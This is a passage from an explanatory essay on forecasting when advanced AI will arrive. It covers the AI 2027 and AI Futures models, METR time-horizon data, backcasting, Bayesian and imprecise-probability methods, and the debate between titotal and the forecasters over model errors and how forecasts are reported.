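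Earlier that month, METR published the results of its investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's AIs on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae, but considered that figure very uncertain.

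This is evidence of acceleration in calendar time, which the AI 2027 model produces even on its exponential curve once AI speeds up research. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI's help, other causes would have raised the pace to only about 1.18 times its old level. Only that remainder could be evidence that doublings are inherently getting easier, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

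The acceleration is also open to doubt. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publishing the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders cannot test them.

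Data from real work, by contrast, suggest slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reports that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. He attributes this to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because a computer must be able to score their tasks. Four months is too short to establish a curve. But if the gap persists, growth could be exponential or faster on METR's tasks while AI's usefulness in actual research grows more slowly, and forecasters would have to decide which of the two their milestone depends on.

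### Running the models backwards

Forecasters can test a model without waiting for new data by running it backwards from its starting date and comparing the result with the past. This is called a backcast. titotal argued that it was a fair test of the AI 2027 model because nothing was special about 2025, so someone who had started the same model in 2022 should have got consistent results.

His backcast gave a research speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022. A value below 1 would mean AI was slowing research down. He calculated that progress in early 2025 would have been 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

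The cause was the interpolation error that had made the model's median about 9 months too early. For earlier dates, the code shrank the whole speed-up instead of only the part above 1, so the speed-up fell from 1.1 towards zero instead of towards 1.

The error also distorted the backcast of time horizons. Before it was corrected, both titotal and the forecasters found that the exponential curve fitted the past tolerably and the superexponential curve fitted poorly. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted much better, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest AIs worse.

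Lifland's central inputs show why. The table gives approximate 80% horizons, counting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured values are estimated as a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's usual ratio.

| | Two years earlier (GPT-4) | Six years earlier (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 50 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Superexponential, with the error | 80 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Superexponential, corrected | 50 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
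| Exponential, with the error | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Exponential, corrected | 20 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

The error made past research too slow, which stretched the earlier doublings on both curves. Only the exponential curve needed this stretching to match past horizons, because it used a doubling time of 4.5 months for a period in which horizons had actually doubled about every 7 months. Doublings on the superexponential curve already get longer going back in time.

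The corrected backcast is weak evidence for superexponential growth, because METR's own exponential, with its longer doubling time, also fits the past well. The exponential curve that fit poorly used the recent pace for the whole period. The forecasters said that the superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck, since they had not checked it before publishing, and that a backcast would have revealed the error.

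The forecasters gave two reasons for not relying heavily on backcasts. METR's trend is a single noisy series that joins three sets of tasks with different properties, and the earliest AIs' results depend on very short tasks that seem different in kind. Lifland thought the two-second figure for GPT-3's 80% horizon was wrong and should be essentially zero. When the forecasters left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a graph for similar reasons, titotal asked why GPT-3's two seconds should be meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight seconds was not.

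The forecasters' doubts about very short tasks are reasonable, but leaving out the earliest AIs because of those doubts makes it harder to tell the curves apart. Curves with a similar recent pace differ most at the ends of the record, as the column for GPT-2 shows. The remaining data cover too short a period to show clearly whether the doubling time has been changing steadily.

### Letting the data set the weights

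Instead of choosing a mixture's weights by judgement alone, a forecaster can update them with Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × P(data | curve) ÷ sum of the same product over all curves

P(data | curve) is the probability of the observed data if the curve is right. When a curve has unknown parameters, the forecaster averages this probability over the values considered plausible before seeing the data. An extra parameter doesn't automatically raise the average, because the average includes values that fit badly. This gives some protection against the overfitting that worried titotal.

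One measurement may shift the weights only slightly. Suppose they start at 45% on superexponential growth, 45% on exponential and 10% on subexponential, and the first doubling is known to take four months. After a year, the three curves predict about 3.4, 3 and 2.8 doublings. If the measured horizon matches the superexponential prediction exactly but could be off by a factor of two either way, the weight on that curve rises to 54% and the weight on the exponential curve falls to 41%.

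Even this overstates how much the forecaster learns, because nobody knows the first doubling time exactly. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.5 months also gives about 3.4 doublings in a year. Once the calculation allows for this uncertainty, the measurement barely favours either curve.

Each additional AI tested adds less evidence than an independent test would, because all the AIs attempt the same tasks and any error in the human completion times affects all their results. Repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task also add little. Nguyen and Fithian found that these attempts either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

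Moss did a calculation of this kind for a curve with a finite-time singularity. He had to specify a distribution for the singularity's date before fitting the curve to METR's data, and the fit barely changed that distribution.

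## What uncertainty do both methods leave out, and how should it be reported?

Bayes' rule can shift weight only between curves the forecaster has already included, and parameter propagation varies only the inputs of an existing model. If every curve and every run leaves out the same obstacle, the forecast gives that obstacle no probability, however wide the distributions are. The AI Futures Model, for example, has no separate input for training data. It assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, so no run stalls because companies run short of useful data.

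A simulation also leaves out the chance that the simulation itself is wrong. The error in AI 2027's research speed-up affected every run, so more runs could not have revealed it. Other forecasts may contain much larger errors. In one, Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute than running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo considered far too high.

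The problem is worst at the late end of a forecast. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend was under seven years old in December 2025, so the rule would extend it to about 2032. The model nevertheless runs into the 2050s and beyond, and its developers accept that a drastic departure from it becomes more likely the further it extrapolates.

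A forecaster can reserve some probability for whatever the methods leave out, as Cotra did when she gave 10% to the possibility that all her anchors were much too low. But the forecaster must then spread that probability across dates without a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead adjust their model's output by judgement and call the result an all-things-considered forecast.

### Adjusting the output by judgement

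In December 2025, both forecasters published adjusted dates alongside the model's output. The table shows these and a related forecast that Lifland gave in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Forecast | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
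| Lifland, AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, median | about mid-2036 | start of 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder, median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AI that does all AI research, median | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland moved his forecast for the automated coder later mainly because he wanted to allow for limitations and mistakes he didn't know about, and because he thought a shortage of data might slow progress a little. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he put the superhuman coder in 2030 although the two AI 2027 models gave August 2027 and December 2028. By that December, he was glad he had. He wanted a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the new model was better tested.

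Lifland moved the third row's date in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and the automation of the wider economy, and he expects both to shorten the period after coding is automated. He therefore put the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder at 60% instead of 43%. Missing factors can make a forecast too late or too early, so the direction of an adjustment depends on which ones the forecaster thinks of.

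Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but the model gave later dates considerable probability. He suspected his intuition was wrong and mostly followed the model, but he added a year, partly out of caution, and widened the distribution in both directions. He put the chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 at 9% and the chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050 at 6%.

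He also gave some weight to extrapolating AI companies' revenue, a method that uses neither time horizons nor effective compute. In December 2025, the leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. But an estimate with different inputs gives some protection against a mistake in the main model.

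Kokotajlo had private information that pointed to earlier dates, planned to revise his forecast within a few months, and expected to move it earlier. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction has a reason to make some of the revision now. In April 2026 he did move his date earlier, though he gave public reasons for the change.

### Can anyone check the adjustment?

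A later correction to the simpler AI 2027 model partly supports Lifland's April 2025 adjustment. It moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, most of the way to his adjusted date of 2030, so he was right that the model's errors made its dates too early. But he helped make the correction, and it doesn't test his adjustment against the date when a superhuman coder actually arrives.

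Lifland's forecast soon moved by more than the December adjustment. By April 2026, his median for the automated coder was back to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's unadjusted output in December. Forecasts have changed even more over longer periods. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. Kokotajlo's was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026.

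Large changes don't prove that the earlier forecasts were bad, because a forecaster should respond to evidence. A wide enough distribution in 2021 could have included all of Lifland's later medians. The record lists only medians, so we can't tell from it whether his distributions were that wide.

Waiting for the outcome may do little to show which forecaster's adjustment was better. Suppose a second forecaster gives dramatic change by the end of 2026 a chance of 2%, compared with Kokotajlo's 9%. If nothing dramatic happens by then, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.08 (98% divided by 91%). Nobody can check a 90th percentile of 2085 for decades. Until then, readers can judge an adjustment mainly by the reasons for it, so it helps that both forecasters published their reasons with the unadjusted dates.

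Averaging the forecasts of people who reason differently also reduces dependence on one model. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) suggests that it would be reasonable to mix three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. They came from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, and their medians were far apart. Such a mixture represents disagreement that no single model contains. It still requires weights for the forecasters, and it leaves out anything all three missed.

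### A set of forecasts instead of one

All these adjustments produce a single distribution. In *Should you go with your best guess* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejects the idea that a rational person must always have a best guess. DiGiovanni applied this view to AI 2027 in an online discussion with Lifland and others.

He imagined a forecaster choosing a median for some input. Both 40 and 50 seem about right, and the forecaster either can't find a reason to prefer one or has reasons for both and can't tell which are stronger. DiGiovanni would then keep every median from 40 to 50. Each median gives its own distribution, and the forecast is the whole set of distributions. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

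An imprecise forecast differs from a wide distribution. Lifland's distribution for the time horizon of a superhuman coder ran from one month to 1,200 years, but its median was exactly ten years. DiGiovanni objects to the exactness of that median. He thinks an intuition is only as reliable as whatever produced it, and people who forecast AGI rarely find out whether their intuitions were right. Success at ordinary forecasting questions doesn't show how precise anyone can be about an event this unusual.

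He thinks intuition has some use. He trusts his own sense that 2060 is an unreasonable median for AGI compared with 2030, because it is based on a lot of reading about AI progress. Someone new to the subject would have less reason to trust the same feeling.

The weight on superexponential growth is a natural place to apply this. In the earlier three-curve example, the chances of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 were 80% on the superexponential curve, 20% on the exponential curve and 2% on the subexponential one. Keep 10% on the subexponential curve, give the superexponential curve a weight of *w*, and give the exponential curve the rest. The overall chance is

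80% × *w* + 20% × (0.9 − *w*) + 2% × 0.1 = 18.2% + 60% × *w*

A weight of 20% gives a chance of 30%, the original weight of 45% gives a chance of 45%, and a weight of 60% gives a chance of 54%. A forecaster who can't choose between weights of 20% and 60% would report a chance of 30% to 54%. If the chance on the superexponential curve could also be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the range would widen to between 26% and 60%.

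The median also changes a lot with the weight. In the earlier example with bell-shaped spreads, it falls from 71 months at a weight of 20% to 43 months at 60%.

Someone who prefers precise probabilities could put a distribution on the weight. If every weight from 20% to 60% is equally likely, the average is 40% and the chance by the end of 2028 is 42%. The formula is linear in *w*, so the result depends only on the average weight, not on the spread around it. DiGiovanni would object that treating the weights as equally likely is another choice the forecaster can't justify.

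DiGiovanni's approach also requires judgement, because a forecaster has to decide where the range ends. METR's data give no more reason to end it at 20% than at 15%, and DiGiovanni admits that he has no exact rule for how much precision is too much. But a range at least shows how much the result depends on a choice the forecaster found arbitrary.

### Do decisions need a single number?

Lifland argues that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone considering it might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before they graduate and still decide to go. If they refuse to think about AGI because it is speculative, they are in effect assuming that it is far away.

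Another participant complained that a range of numbers isn't a probability, just as it isn't a number, and that DiGiovanni wouldn't state a median. DiGiovanni replied that his beliefs were still probabilistic, only less precise, and that he could still call some events more likely than others. He thought forecasters with imprecise beliefs would communicate more openly by publishing imprecise forecasts, which are still quantitative.

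The range of 30% to 54% is enough for some decisions. Suppose preparing for the milestone costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 4 if it arrives by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 25%, which it is at every weight in the range. If the benefit is only 3, the chance has to be above a third, so preparing isn't worthwhile at the lowest weights. With a precise forecast of 45%, preparing is worthwhile in both cases, but in the second that conclusion depends on the weight the forecaster couldn't settle.

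The choice then needs another rule. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the set is best. With a benefit of 3, preparing has a worst expected result of 0.3 × 3 − 1, or a loss of 0.1, so doing nothing is better under this rule. A commenter on the forecasters' reply to titotal thought that people who refuse to base life decisions on probabilities really have a rule like this in mind. He admitted that nobody had worked out the theory properly, but still thought building a model was better than not building one, because it narrows the set.

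Lifland agreed with DiGiovanni that nobody can determine the model's parameters precisely. He valued the model mainly as a framework for thinking about AI progress and a way to show his reasoning. DiGiovanni then asked whether the precise distributions were only illustrations, and worried that they would mislead readers if so. His concern is fair because a reader who sees one published curve cannot tell that the forecaster would have been equally happy with another.

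### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's objection was to how people used the forecast as well as to how the forecasters built it. As a physicist, he expects a model to have strong conceptual support or to fit existing data before anyone makes decisions with it, and he thought the AI 2027 model had neither. He was most opposed to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", which he said he had seen happen. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast was mistaken. He declined to offer a forecast of his own because he thought precise yearly predictions would only strengthen overconfidence.

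The AI 2027 forecasters replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. They compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but can leave planners less surprised by one. They said people would rely on intuition alone if they had no model, and they thought combining intuition with a model was better. They also favoured robust plans, but wanted these to cover the possibility of AGI arriving soon.

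Lifland pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't lead to any particular plan. It could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, which leaves only a 0.5% chance that it arrives in the next five. It could also mean giving some weight to the views of AI company leaders, who often expect AGI within a few years. These interpretations support very different plans, and people have to discuss probabilities to choose between them.

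In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets titotal's central complaint as saying that the model contains too little uncertainty, and he agrees. He thinks the forecasters used the different growth curves to represent uncertainty in general instead of putting a full distribution on every input. He considers most AI forecasts overconfident for similar reasons. But he thinks it is wrong to hold these models to the standard of physics, because decisions can't wait for a model that good. He also thinks a model must meet some minimum standard to be useful, even if it is the least bad one available, and that this one does.

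Mowshowitz also stresses that more uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as late ones. One of his readers replied that the two directions aren't equal, since a forecast centred on 2027 can be only slightly too late but can be too early by any number of years. Lifland's December adjustment, for example, moved his 90th percentile by 23 years, while his adjusted 10th percentile of mid-2027 was only a year and a half away.

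Someone who works on AI governance replied to titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepting the technical criticisms but not the advice. This person had also been suspicious of the superexponential curve, and had set its probability to about zero when trying the code. But they argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that far more people underreact to AI progress than overreact. They had found people making decisions because of AI 2027, such as saving less or delaying having children for a few years, and thought these seemed reasonable hedges against advanced AI arriving early.

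The writer doubted that a robust plan exists for AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise first. Doing half of each could work badly in both cases, so the relative chances of early and late arrival matter a great deal, and even a rough model may help. The writer conceded that a false alarm in governance could do more harm than a late response, because it damages credibility.

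A flawed model is more useful for some decisions than for others. Fixing the AI 2027 model's problems lowered its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A plan that made sense at any chance above 10% would still have made sense after that change, but one that required a chance above 50% would not. titotal's warning therefore applies most strongly to high-stakes, irreversible decisions that depend on a particular year.

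Ord uses the decision to write a book as an example of a choice that doesn't require a precise forecast. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were anywhere between 10% and 40%, the book would keep 60% to 90% of its value, and many authors would make the same choice across that whole range.

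### The curve that the model had not produced

The simplified curve on the AI 2027 website rose steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. It looked like output from the timelines model, but the forecasters had drawn it separately, and titotal called it a false graph. He also objected that Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had cited new AIs' results that fell near the curve as support for the forecast.

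Well after titotal's critique, the forecasters found that even the simplified curve was wrong. The code had applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. For example, a horizon of 16 minutes is four doublings above one minute. Doubling the logarithm takes the horizon to eight doublings, or 256 minutes, and doubling it again takes the horizon to 16, or almost 1,100 hours. Each doubling of the logarithm therefore contains twice as many doublings of the horizon as the one before.

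The mistaken curve was at the edge of the range of paths the model produced. It rose faster than the model's central path during 2025, then ended up in a similar place at the start of 2027. The intended curve was well within the range.

The forecasters apologised for the bug and agreed that they should have used a path from the model or labelled the curve more clearly. Lifland had planned to replace it before publication but ran out of time. They later added paths from the model to the graph and explained the change. But they thought titotal had exaggerated the mistake's importance. The new results were further above the model's central path than above the published curve, so using that path would have made the results look like stronger evidence for early dates.

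They were right about the direction, but the curve still misled readers about the model. A result close to a published line looks like a successful prediction, but if that result is well above the model's central path, it suggests that AI is progressing faster than the model projected. That may support earlier dates, but it doesn't show that the model predicts well.

### A median, separate curves or an interactive model

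The name AI 2027 caused a similar problem with dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 but his median was 2028. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland later said the team had kept 2027 partly because changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

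Several newspapers later compared that most likely year with a median from the new model. The AI Futures Project objected that this mixed two statistics. Comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2027, with his median as of January 2026, the end of 2030, suggests a delay of almost four years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half.

Reporting only the median hides most of a skewed distribution. Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its most likely year is 2028 and its median is 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord splits the probability by US presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. He thinks most people who hear "four years" will assume it means three to five, and will consider the forecast discredited if the year passes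 uneventfully.

One reader of Ord's essay suggested reporting the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This gives a sense of the spread but doesn't explain where it comes from.

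Separate results for each curve show part of the reason for the uncertainty and let readers apply their own weights, but readers may choose the curve they like best. Ord warns policymakers against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. Publishing the weights and the combined forecast next to the separate results makes that harder to do by accident.

When many inputs matter, reporting separate results becomes impractical and an interactive model is more useful. The AI Futures Model's website has five main sliders for the most influential inputs, and checkboxes that turn off parts of the model. Readers can set *d* to 1 to see what happens without superexponential growth. Johnson had asked for tests of this kind on the AI 2027 model.

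But few readers will change the sliders, so the date produced by the default values becomes the headline forecast. The site originally opened with Lifland's median inputs, and several newspapers reported the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's view. The developers had stated that the inputs were Lifland's, but later switched the default to Kokotajlo's. The opening date also comes from a single run with each input set to its median, not from the median of many runs.

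Even experts can find such a model hard to follow. The number of parameters overwhelmed Kwa, and he couldn't find all the equations in one place. He felt he understood the model reasonably well only after talking to two members of the team for about an hour. Readers can change any assumption that has a slider, but they can't add a data shortage, which the developers left out. To account for it, they have to compare the model's output with the forecasters' all-things-considered dates and read the reasons for the difference.
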